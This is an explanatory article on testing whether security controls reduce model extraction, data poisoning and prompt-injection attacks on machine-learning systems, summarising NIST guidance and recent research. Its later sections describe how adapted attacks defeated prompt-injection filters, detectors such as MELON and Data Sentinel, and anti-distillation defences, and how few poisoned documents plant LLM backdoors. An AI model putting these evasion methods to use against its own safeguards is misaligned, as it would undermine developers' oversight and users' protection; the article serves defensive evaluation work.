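# Testing whether security controls reduce attacks on machine-learning systems

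## Attacks on learned systems and the controls meant to stop them

A learned system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, image classifiers and large language models are learned systems. During training, developers gather data and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the data. During deployment, users send inputs to the finished model and get answers, often through an application programming interface (API) for which the provider charges by the query.

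Attackers can target a learned system during both training and use without breaking in. Training data often comes from public sources that anyone can contribute to, so an outsider can influence what the model learns. Anyone with an account can query the model, and a large enough collection of its answers contains much of what the developer paid to put into it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who obtained the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

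Providers respond to attacks with security controls, such as a cap on queries or a check on where data came from. A control can behave as specified and still leave attackers about as successful as before, so testing whether it makes attacks less successful requires attacking the system.

### The NIST taxonomy

Much of the field's common vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists three goals for attacks on predictive systems, which classify or forecast. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise gives the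 attacker restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, where the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce. Supply chain attacks, which exploit data, models or software from third parties, have their own heading.

This scheme classes copying a model through its query interface as a privacy compromise, even though the secret belongs to a company rather than a person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field uses "privacy" where traditional computer security would use "confidentiality". The attacker needs only query access. Tampering with training data requires control over part of that data. It is an attack on availability if the attacker aims to degrade the model's overall performance, and on integrity if the aim is to change its behaviour on a few chosen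 inputs.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups the same attacks by direction, with poisoning running from data to model and extraction from model to model. It also notes that the two can interact. In one experiment it cites, planting hidden behaviour in a model made later attempts to copy the model less effective, so a tester who studies each attack in isolation can miss such interactions.

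### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and using its answers. The model that the attacker queries is the victim model, and the one that the attacker trains on the answers is the student model. (Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call them the target and the substitute.)

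Suppose a software firm sells access to a model that sorts customers' emails into complaints, orders and everything else. A rival wants the same product without paying people to label emails.

1. The rival chooses its queries: 20,000 emails from public archives, roughly like those that the firm's customers send.
2. It submits them through the API and stores the label that comes back for each.
3. It trains a student model on the 20,000 pairs of email and label, just as if human annotators had supplied the labels.

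To test the copy, the rival gives both models 1,000 fresh emails and measures how often they agree, which researchers call fidelity. If agreement is too low, the rival can find the kinds of email on which the copy does worst, query the victim about more of those, and train the copy again. Zhao and colleagues stress this refinement because each round makes the next queries more informative, which reduces the total number the attacker needs.

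That total matters a good deal for any control that works by counting. The attacker's query budget is the number of answers it can collect from the victim model, and the budget an attack requires varies enormously. Take a lender's model that computes a probability of default p from two inputs by logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A logistic regression model with two inputs has three parameters, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. An attacker who knows this form can find them with three queries, because each returned probability gives a linear equation in the parameters. If the model returns 0.12 for the input (0, 0), 0.27 for (1, 0) and 0.62 for (0, 1), then b is about −2, w₁ about 1 and w₂ about 2.5, and the attacker has the whole model. The earliest extraction attacks, by Tramèr and colleagues, worked on several online services that offered logistic regression, decision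 trees and neural networks.

Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction of large neural networks is impossible in general, and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive (NP-hard). Attackers therefore settle for a student model that performs the task about as well. Carlini and colleagues did, however, recover the internal width and one layer of production language models using only queries.

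A rate limit caps the number of queries that one account can send in a given period. It acts on step 2, the collection of answers. Choosing the emails and training the student both happen on the rival's own machines, out of the provider's reach. At 1,000 queries a day, a rival with one account needs 20 days to collect its 20,000 labels. Against the lender's model the same limit achieves nothing, because the attack is over after three queries. (How to test such limits is the subject of "Testing a rate limit against model extraction".)

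### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing data in a training set or other data store so that the system using it behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced the first attack of this kind, BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class.

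The attacker also has to get the images into somebody's training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to do this, which exploits the common practice of distributing a large dataset as a list of web addresses and leaving each user to download the files. Suppose such a list labels several hundred addresses on one domain "umbrella", and the domain's owner lets the registration lapse.

1. The attacker buys the domain and places photographs of knives at those addresses, each knife bearing a small yellow sticker.
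2. A developer downloads everything on the list, and so collects the knives under the label "umbrella".
3. The developer trains a classifier for screening photographs of hand luggage, and the classifier picks up the link between yellow stickers and umbrellas.
4. Months later the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a knife, and the classifier reports an umbrella.

The model still classifies knives without stickers correctly, so the developer's accuracy tests on ordinary photographs show nothing wrong. This makes a backdoor harder to notice than poisoning that degrades the whole model, which usually shows up in standard performance figures. A backdoor is also harder to carry out, because the attacker must control some of the data both during training and when the model is used.

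Few cases of poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they list involve systems that kept learning from whatever data they received. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that other malicious emails would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led the service to misclassify that family.

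A provenance check verifies where data came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. It acts on step 2, after the data is placed and before training. In the simplest form, the dataset's publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and puts it in the list beside the file's address. The developer recomputes each hash after downloading and discards the files that don't match. The pictures of knives fail this check because the hashes in the list were computed from pictures of umbrellas.

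Had the attacker owned the domain before the publisher compiled the list, the hashes would match and the knives would go through. The emails sent to poison Gmail's filter would pose the same difficulty. They were exactly what their senders had written, and nobody had altered them on the way. ("Testing provenance checks on training data" deals with how developers verify origin.)

### Why a control can pass its tests and fail to stop attackers

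A control, which Vassilev and colleagues call a "mitigation", is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Rate limits and provenance checks are examples. Testers usually judge whether a control works by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. If 18 of 20 attempts succeed, the rate is 90%. The rate means little without the attacker's budget, which is the queries, time, money and accounts available for each attempt, because an attack that fails with 7,000 answered queries may well succeed with 20,000.

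The choice of attack also matters. A fixed attack is one the tester chose without regard to the control, while an adapted attack was designed or tuned against that particular control. Adapting an attack can require deep knowledge of a model's internals, or just five minutes looking up the rate limits in the provider's public documentation.

The results can differ greatly, as the example of the email-sorting firm shows. Suppose the firm limits every account to 1,000 queries a day. An engineer runs a conformance test, which establishes whether a control is installed and behaves as specified. She sends 1,000 queries and gets 1,000 answers, and the next query returns an error. The following morning the count starts again from zero. A second account has its own count, as it should, so the limit passes every functional test.

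The rival wants to build, within a week, a student model that agrees with the victim on at least 90% of new emails. Suppose that 18 out of 20 attempts succeed with no limit in place. A tester then repeats the same attack, from one account, with the limit in place. The attack collects only 7,000 answers in the week, and 2 out of 20 attempts succeed, so the success rate falls from 90% to 10%.

Then the rival opens 50 accounts and sends 400 emails through each. It gets all 20,000 answers on the first day, and since they are the same answers as before, it succeeds as often as it did with no limit. The limit never takes effect because no account reaches it. In its logs, the firm sees 50 customers, each using 40% of a day's allowance.

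Nothing in the conformance test was wrong. The limit counts queries per account, as its specification requires, while the quality of the student depends on the total number of answers, whichever account collected them. Nor was the test with a single account wrong, as a statement about attackers who use a single account. The limit has even achieved something, because the rival must now obtain fifty accounts where one used to do. If opening an account takes an email address, that is an afternoon's work. If it takes a verified company and a payment card, some attackers will give up, and a tester can only find out how much this is worth by counting accounts as part of the budget. (Other kinds of test come up in "Penetration tests, red teaming and attacks adapted to the control".)

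Fifty accounts is a small number compared with real campaigns. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accuses three AI companies of training on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account over the whole of the activity, less than a single day's allowance in the invented case, though some accounts may have sent far more. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic found that banning accounts one at a time also did little, because a new account replaced each banned one. It also found that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests.

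### What NIST states about the limits of current mitigations

Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about nearly every defence they cover because security is hard to prove in machine learning. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that can be proved secure under certain conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, and a new attack technique can defeat them.

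Against model extraction, they list measures such as limiting user queries and detecting suspicious ones, but warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get round these and advise using them with caution. They add that the mathematical guarantees of differential privacy don't cover extraction, because they protect the training data and not the model.

They call comparing hashes a basic integrity check against poisoning through hijacked domains. Filtering could in principle catch poisoned samples that the hashes miss, but they think finding these in a very large body of text or images may be very difficult. They suggest, among other measures, combining filters with cryptographic proof of origin, but consider it unclear how well any of these defenses will work as attacks grow more sophisticated.

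Vassilev and colleagues say that controls are hard to judge because reliable benchmarks are scarce and papers make such different assumptions that their results routinely cannot be compared. Many defences looked strong when published but were soon broken by attacks their inventors had not tried. In the neighbouring field of evasion, where attackers alter a model's inputs to fool it, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by designing attacks against each one. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that whoever proposes a mitigation should also try to break it and measure any loss in accuracy or other properties. They concede that this is slow and difficult, which is partly why so few people do it well.

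They still see value in testing despite the missing guarantees. An adversarial test before release can close off many routes of attack, and can make a successful attack require more effort than would-be attackers are willing or able to put in.

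## Stating what the control is supposed to prevent

To make a control testable, its owner has to name a result that the control is supposed to prevent. A tester who then produces that result has refuted the claim that the control prevents it. Statements such as "we have a rate limit" and "we check provenance" are true whenever the control is in place, whatever attackers do, so no attack can test them.

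*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes stating what safeguards must prevent the first step of an evaluation. The developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent such use, then states which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. The principles were written for safeguards against misuse and don't cover model theft, but the same step applies to controls against theft.

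### Writing the claim

A claim about a security control is testable only if it specifies an attacker, a goal, a threshold for success and a comparison. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives an early formal version. It counts an extraction attack as successful if an attacker using at most q queries has probability at least γ of obtaining a student model whose error relative to the victim is at most ε. The owner of a control can then claim that no attacker limited to q queries reaches error ε or less with probability γ or more, and others can challenge any of the three numbers.

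If the definition of an attack has no threshold for success, a tester can't tell whether a control prevented it. For example, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the attacker's aim only as replicating how the victim model responds, without specifying how close the copy has to be.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes its attacker by knowledge, incentives, actions and resources, which is a useful checklist. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) divides the resources further. It separates the query budget from the data budget, which is the number of different inputs the attacker has available to send, and specifies the interface, meaning what the API accepts and returns. Of these, a rate limit restricts only the query budget.

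For the firm that sells email sorting, a full claim might read:

> The attacker knows how the limit works, has a public archive of unlabelled emails, and can spend $10,000 and 30 days. The attacker's goal is to train a student model that agrees with the firm's model on 90% of new customer emails. With the limit, at most one attempt in ten will succeed, compared with nine in ten without it.

The firm can tell without running an attack that this is almost certainly false with its limit of 1,000 queries a day. One account can collect 30,000 answers in 30 days, and the rival needs only 20,000.

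Suppose the firm now opens accounts only to registered companies and allows each new account 1,000 answers in its first month. If a shell company costs the rival 2,000 dollars, then, leaving query fees aside, the rival can afford five accounts and get 5,000 answers. That is fewer than the 7,000 with which the attack succeeded 10% of the time, so the claim could be true and is worth testing. But it depends heavily on the price of an account. If resellers offer verified accounts at 50 dollars, the rival can afford 200 accounts and get 200,000 answers. The tester should therefore find out what accounts cost before training any student models.

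For the developer of the luggage classifier, who compares hashes after downloading a public dataset, the claim might be:

> The attacker can buy lapsed domains after the dataset is published, knows that the developer compares hashes, and has 10,000 dollars and six months to spend. This attacker cannot make the trained classifier classify more than 5% of knives with a yellow sticker as umbrellas. Without the hash comparison, the same attacker can get 90% of them classified as umbrellas.

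The words "after the dataset's publication" exclude an attacker who already owned the domain, because the hashes cannot stop that attacker. The claim should state this restriction so that readers can object to it.

Some security goals don't fit this form. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that much work on language models tries to stop attackers with no stated limits from producing "harmful" outputs, a term with no formal definition. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem can be valuable when the danger is plain, but progress can be measured only on well-defined problems. Copying a classifier and planting a specific backdoor are among the easier attacks to evaluate, because a test set can show whether the attacker succeeded.

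### The chain from the control to the harm

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) distinguishes measures of a control's implementation from measures of its effectiveness, efficiency and business impact. According to the guide, assessing a control means asking both whether it performs as intended and whether it achieves the desired results. In machine-learning systems, a training run comes between the control and the harm, so it helps to measure at three points.

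| What to measure | Rate limit | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| Events at the control | Requests refused | Records rejected |
| What the attacker still obtains | Answers collected | Poisoned records admitted |
| Final harm | Ability of the student model | Backdoor success |

The first row can improve greatly while the last barely changes. Suppose the email firm adds a cap of ten requests a minute. The rival's script resends refused queries until most of them go through, and over the month the firm refuses 180,000 requests, up from none. The rival ends with 18,000 answers instead of 20,000. Its student agrees with the victim on 91% of new emails, down from 92%, which is still above the threshold. A report that lists only blocked requests would make the cap look very effective.

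Part of the gap comes from the retries, which inflate the count of refusals. The rest comes from the weak link between the number of answers and the quality of the student. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) attacked a classifier of small photographs that was 95.54% accurate. Querying it with half of the classifier's training images produced a student with 92.09% accuracy, and using only a tenth of them produced one with 79.21%. A limit that halves the attacker's answers may therefore lower the student's accuracy by three or four points.

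The link can be weaker still for poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise ended above 200 for every model size.

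If a provenance check rejects half of an attacker's 500 poisoned documents, 250 still get through, and on these results the backdoor works as well as before. To let through only 100, the check would have to reject 80% of the 500, or 98% if the attacker placed 5,000. A rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the tester also knows how many documents the attacker can place.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also varies with the attack. In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests worked 87.88% of the time with 400 poisoned examples and 82.71% with 100, so removing three quarters of the examples lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.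 The figure of 250 should therefore not be assumed to apply to other systems.

A lack of refusals can also mislead, because it may mean either that attackers have given up or that they have spread their queries over fifty accounts. Still, refusal logs are easy to collect and available the same day, whereas measuring the final harm requires training a student model. Once testers have measured how a student's ability rises with the number of answers it is trained on, they can use that number to estimate the harm until attackers learn to get more from the same answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026) found that students which gave more weight to the most valuable examples recovered substantially more ability than the usual passive evaluation suggested.

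### Compared with what?

The most obvious comparison is with the same attacker when the control is off. Suppose a tester attacks the email firm with the limit on and succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts. If the tester also succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts with the limit off, the limit made no difference, and the attack was failing for some other reason, such as a mistake in the code that trains the student. Without the second run, the tester could mistake those failures for evidence that the limit works.

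*DistillGuard* (2026) shows how much less effective defences can look when compared with an undefended baseline. It tested nine configurations of defences against distillation (training a student model on another model's outputs) on three benchmarks, and expressed each result relative to a student trained with no defence, so 1.0 means no protection. Of the 27 results, 26 lay between 0.930 and 1.026, and in a few cases the defended model produced a better student than the undefended one. The exception was 0.463, for withholding the model's written-out reasoning on one set of mathematics problems. The attacker was naive and its student came from the same model family as the defended model, so this result may not hold against a more determined attacker.

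Keeping the attacker the same means keeping the money, time, knowledge and goal the same. The method may differ, because an attacker who meets a limit will look for a way round it. ("Penetration tests, red teaming and attacks adapted to the control" covers how testers do this.)

People more often forget the other comparison, with what the attacker could achieve without touching the system at all. Shafran and colleagues trained student models on the victim's full probabilities, on its bare labels, and on the dataset's true labels. All three did about equally well. The victim therefore served as a labelling service, and not necessarily the cheapest one. Shafran and colleagues estimated that having people label all 60,000 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One published attack that generates its own images needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than human labelling only if each query costs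 less than 0.012 cents.

The rival in the email example could also pay people to label emails. At the 4 cents per label that Shafran and colleagues quote for one service, 20,000 emails would cost 800 dollars. Even with a perfect rate limit, the rival would then have a model about as accurate as the one it meant to copy.

A little notation makes the point general. Let a be the accuracy of the best student the attacker can train with the control off, b the accuracy with the control on, and c the accuracy of the best model it can build without the victim. The attacker will use whichever is best, so the control costs it

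max(a, c) − max(b, c)

If a is 92%, b is 84% and c is 70%, the control takes away 8 percentage points. If c is 91% instead, the control takes away 1 point, but a tester who measured only a and b would still report 8.

The size of c depends on the task. Shafran and colleagues expect medical data, for instance, to be costly to collect and label, though their experiments covered only classifiers. For language models, Libon and colleagues compare the student with the same model before it has seen any of the victim's answers. In one earlier evaluation that they re-examined, students trained on heavily defended answers did worse than this baseline. That result alone overstates the defence, because no sensible attacker would have used the answers in that state. Once Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages, training on the answers helped again.

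In the poisoning example, the corresponding baseline is a classifier trained on clean data and tested on knives with stickers. If it mistakes 4% of them for umbrellas, a 5% rate in the real classifier is hardly evidence of a backdoor. A tester who skips this baseline will blame the provenance check for ordinary errors. The extra training run is affordable for a photograph classifier, but Rando and colleagues note that a single run can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Clean baselines are therefore often missing for the models where people most want them.

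### Choosing the attacker

Testing against a worst-case attacker shows how much a control can withstand, while testing against a realistic one shows how much risk the control's owner currently faces. The worst-case attacker needs limits because, as Shafran and colleagues observe, an attacker with unlimited queries can eventually copy almost anything. Every control would then fail, and the test could not distinguish stronger controls from weaker ones. A tester can usefully limit the attacker's resources and then look for the most effective attack within that limit.

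Testing a control only against weak attackers makes it look more effective than it is. Libon and colleagues studied antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's choice of words so that student models trained on its output learn less. Its designers had reported that students lost about 40% of their accuracy when the attacker put each of 5,231 mathematics questions to the model once. Libon and colleagues removed repetitions and asked again where the answer was wrong. With twice as many queries, they recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the three mildest of five settings. Where the API let users write the start of the model's reply, starting it with the word "First" and allowing more queries did nearly the same at all five. These attacks need neither wealth nor rare skill. Rando and colleagues add that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but that their worst-case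 security has barely improved, which matters more as the damage from a single success grows.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue in *FRAME* that technical tests of robustness overlook whether anyone could carry out the attack on the deployed system. Their method has the system's owner answer a questionnaire about one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, then combines the answers with success rates from published experiments to rank attacks by risk. This doesn't test a control, but it can help the owner decide which claims to test. Many published extraction attacks assume that the attacker has samples of the victim's training data or similar data, and Shafran and colleagues think this assumption often exaggerates the practical threat.

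Realistic attackers also choose which abilities to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites campaigns reported by Anthropic that concentrated on a few valuable abilities, such as reasoning, tool use and coding. A claim that a control lowers a student model's average score over fifty tasks could be true even if the attacker still copied the one ability it wanted.

A test can combine the two kinds of attacker by using a realistic attacker's budget and the worst-case attacker's method. Libon and colleagues recommend much the same. They would base the budget on what the attacker could afford relative to its next-best alternative, and set it at least as high as what a legitimate customer would spend to get usable answers. By that standard, 10,000 dollars is too much for the email firm's rival, who can get the labels for 800 dollars, but it would be a reasonable budget for copying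 a model whose answers nobody else sells.

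## Penetration tests, red teaming and attacks adapted to the control

After a control's owner writes down a claim about it, someone has to try to prove the claim wrong. People use the names of the established tests loosely. A report titled "penetration test" may contain the output of an automated scan, and a "red-team result" may be a score on a published list of attacks. The conclusions a reader can draw depend on what the testers were free to do.

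### Conformance tests, penetration tests and red teaming

The engineer who sent 1,001 queries to the email firm's API was running a conformance test. She worked from the specification, so any colleague using it would have got the same result. SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing controls, follows this pattern. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms, and record each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

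A penetration test is an authorised attempt to get past a system's controls. The owner and the testers first agree in writing which systems and methods the testers may use, on which dates, and when they must stop. SP 800-115, NIST's guide to technical security testing, calls this agreement the "rules of engagement" and divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The email firm might hire two specialists for a fortnight, let them open 100 accounts, and ask them to collect 20,000 answers within a week. On the first morning, the specialists would probably think of using fifty accounts.

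In red teaming, testers pursue an attacker's goal by any permitted route. Here the goal is a working copy of the model, and the testers don't have to use the API. If the firm's website had a demonstration page where visitors could paste in emails and see how the model sorts them, with no account or limit, the red team could collect its 20,000 labels there. The API limit would still be working, and a penetration test confined to the API would find nothing wrong.

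| | Conformance test | Penetration test | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Engineers or auditors with the specification | Authorised specialists, often from outside | A team playing a particular attacker |
| Scope | One control | Agreed systems and methods | One goal, any permitted route |
| Meaning of a pass, or of a failure to get in | The control is in place and behaves as specified | These testers found no way past it in the time they had | This team found no route to the goal in the time it had |
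| Meaning of a fault, or of a success in getting in | The control is missing or defective | Someone with the same means can get past it | Someone with the same means can reach the goal, perhaps without meeting the control |

A successful attack is much stronger evidence about a control than a failed one. A single student model that agrees with the victim on 90% of emails refutes the claim that the limit makes copying impossible, however many testers failed before. How much a failed attack shows depends on who tried it, how long they tried and what they knew. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break it.

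Most penetration tests and red-team exercises do not measure how often attacks succeed. The testers stop once they get in, and one success in one attempt cannot refute the claim that at most one attempt in ten succeeds. To test that claim, a firm needs testers who can choose their methods freely, as in a penetration test, and who make many attempts with the control on and with it off, as in an experiment. An adapted evaluation meets both requirements.

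### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

The easiest way to measure how often attacks succeed against a control is to run a published collection of attacks and count how many work. Because everyone can use the same collection, results are easy to repeat and compare. Much of the evidence on how misleading these results can be comes from defences for language models, especially agents, which use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bill, to make it carry out the attacker's task. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Defences against these attacks differ from rate limits and provenance checks, but researchers have repeatedly tested the same defence against both fixed attacks and attacks adapted to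 it, so the two kinds of test can be compared.

A fixed set of attacks can make a control look more effective than it is, because the control's designers have seen those attacks or very similar ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small language model to resist injections, using standard attacks and new ones generated by an attacking model. The average success rate of fixed attacks left out of the training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. However, the rate for one family of those attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a search aimed at the retrained model succeeded 40.0% of the time. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, so the model learned to resist those templates more than injection in general.

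Controls can also react to a feature of the test attacks that is unrelated to the danger. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put deceptive pop-ups on copies of ten real websites and measured how often an agent signed in, granted a permission or downloaded a file on the attacker's behalf. For an agent that reads both the screen and the page's code, the SnapGuard detector cut the attack success rate from 89.3% to 15.9%. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which the plain borders in the test screenshots triggered. Once the attacker could change the wording and background of the page, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

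Some fixed attacks can fail even against undefended systems. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard injection in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, never succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-5 Mini. Any defence added to that agent would therefore score a perfect 0% attack success rate. An attack tuned to the undefended agent succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Twelve defences under adapted attack

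In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, attacked 12 defences, each with a method tuned to it. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to keep it near zero.

The researchers used existing kinds of attack. Each automated method repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and writes new inputs from the most promising ones. In one method, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after reading the defended system's responses, with up to 800 queries per case. Another uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model, which the researchers also gave the methods section of the paper describing the defence. A third follows the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter its output, but the researchers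 found it unreliable and used it on only one defence. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences fall into four groups. Three of the defences change the instructions around the model's input. Spotlighting marks off text so that the model can tell data from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third, RPO, adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.

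Three other controls train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, the benchmark's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, while the search reached 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

Four of the tested controls are filters, which are separate models that inspect text for signs of an attack. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

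The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret word, and its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The adapted attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON's design, and 95% when the attacker knew it.

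For the defences tested on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues also give results with the defence off, which many evaluations omit. These are their figures for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
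| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON both block every attack in the fixed-attack test, but under the search, PIGuard lowers the success rate by 29 percentage points and MELON by 11. PIGuard also nearly halves the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate how much a strong defence slows the attacker.

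Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting make a model no more robust than having no defence. That fits the table, but their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. The search succeeded against that model in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, and a gap of 28 points over 80 cases is too large to attribute to chance in which cases were sampled. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would bring high success against GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, but the published runs don't establish it.

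The contest allowed a comparison between people and the automated search on 29 combinations of defence, model and task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people because hundreds of them could try each combination, whereas the search had a single run and its results vary a good deal from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, an owner who relied on the automated search alone would have passed nine combinations that people broke.

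People commonly call such contests red teaming, as Nasr and colleagues do. But participants had a set goal and could reach it only by writing text for one place in a simulated environment. Under the definitions used here, the contest was an adapted attack carried out by people, and it could not have found anything like the email firm's demonstration page.

The contest also shows why a tester must say what counts as one attempt. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of the texts that people submitted against one model succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have caused this difference, because people had very different levels of skill and submitted as often as they liked, and prizes for the shortest successful text encouraged them to keep submitting after they had won. When measuring an attack success rate, a tester should count everything an attacker does with one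 full budget as one attempt, however many queries that takes.

### Running an adapted evaluation

The procedure is much the same whether the control is a filter, a rate limit or a provenance check.

1. Disclose the control to the testers. For a rate limit, this means the caps, the period over which they run, how the provider links accounts to one another, and what triggers a review. For a provenance check, it means which fields the check covers and when it runs. Keys and passwords stay secret. He and colleagues draw the line in the same place: their attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials.
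2. Let the testers tune their attack against the live control. They need to see at least whether each attempt succeeded. Richer feedback, such as a filter's confidence score, often speeds up the search.
3. Fix the budget beforehand, in queries, money, accounts and days, and take it from the claim. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten tries per page and Nasr and colleagues up to 800 queries per case, so their rates are not comparable.
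4. Try several different attacks, including the fixed ones, and report the best attack for each control separately.
5. Give the testers the same freedom and budget with the control off.
6. Inspect the successes by hand.

A formula makes the fourth step precise. Let A(B) be the set of attacks the testers tried that cost no more than budget B, and let s(a, c) be the success rate of attack a when the control is in state c, on or off. The figure to report is

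S(c, B) = max s(a, c), taken over all attacks a in A(B)

Evaluators must find the highest attack success rate against each control before averaging across controls. Suppose one attack beats a rate limit 80% of the time and a provenance check 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Averaging the two attacks gives 45% for each control, but an attacker facing either control would pick the more effective attack and succeed 80% of the time.

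Taking the best result from many attacks can also exaggerate success. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each one 20 times, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times, a measured rate of 25% or higher. Testers can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of runs and measuring its success on new ones. Zhang and colleagues did this by running each selected page three more times after the search ended.

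Hand inspection matters because automated searches optimise a score that never exactly matches the goal. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times. This made the target more likely to echo the phrase, which earned a high score without showing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand. A student model can similarly give a tester misleading results if its training data included the test emails.

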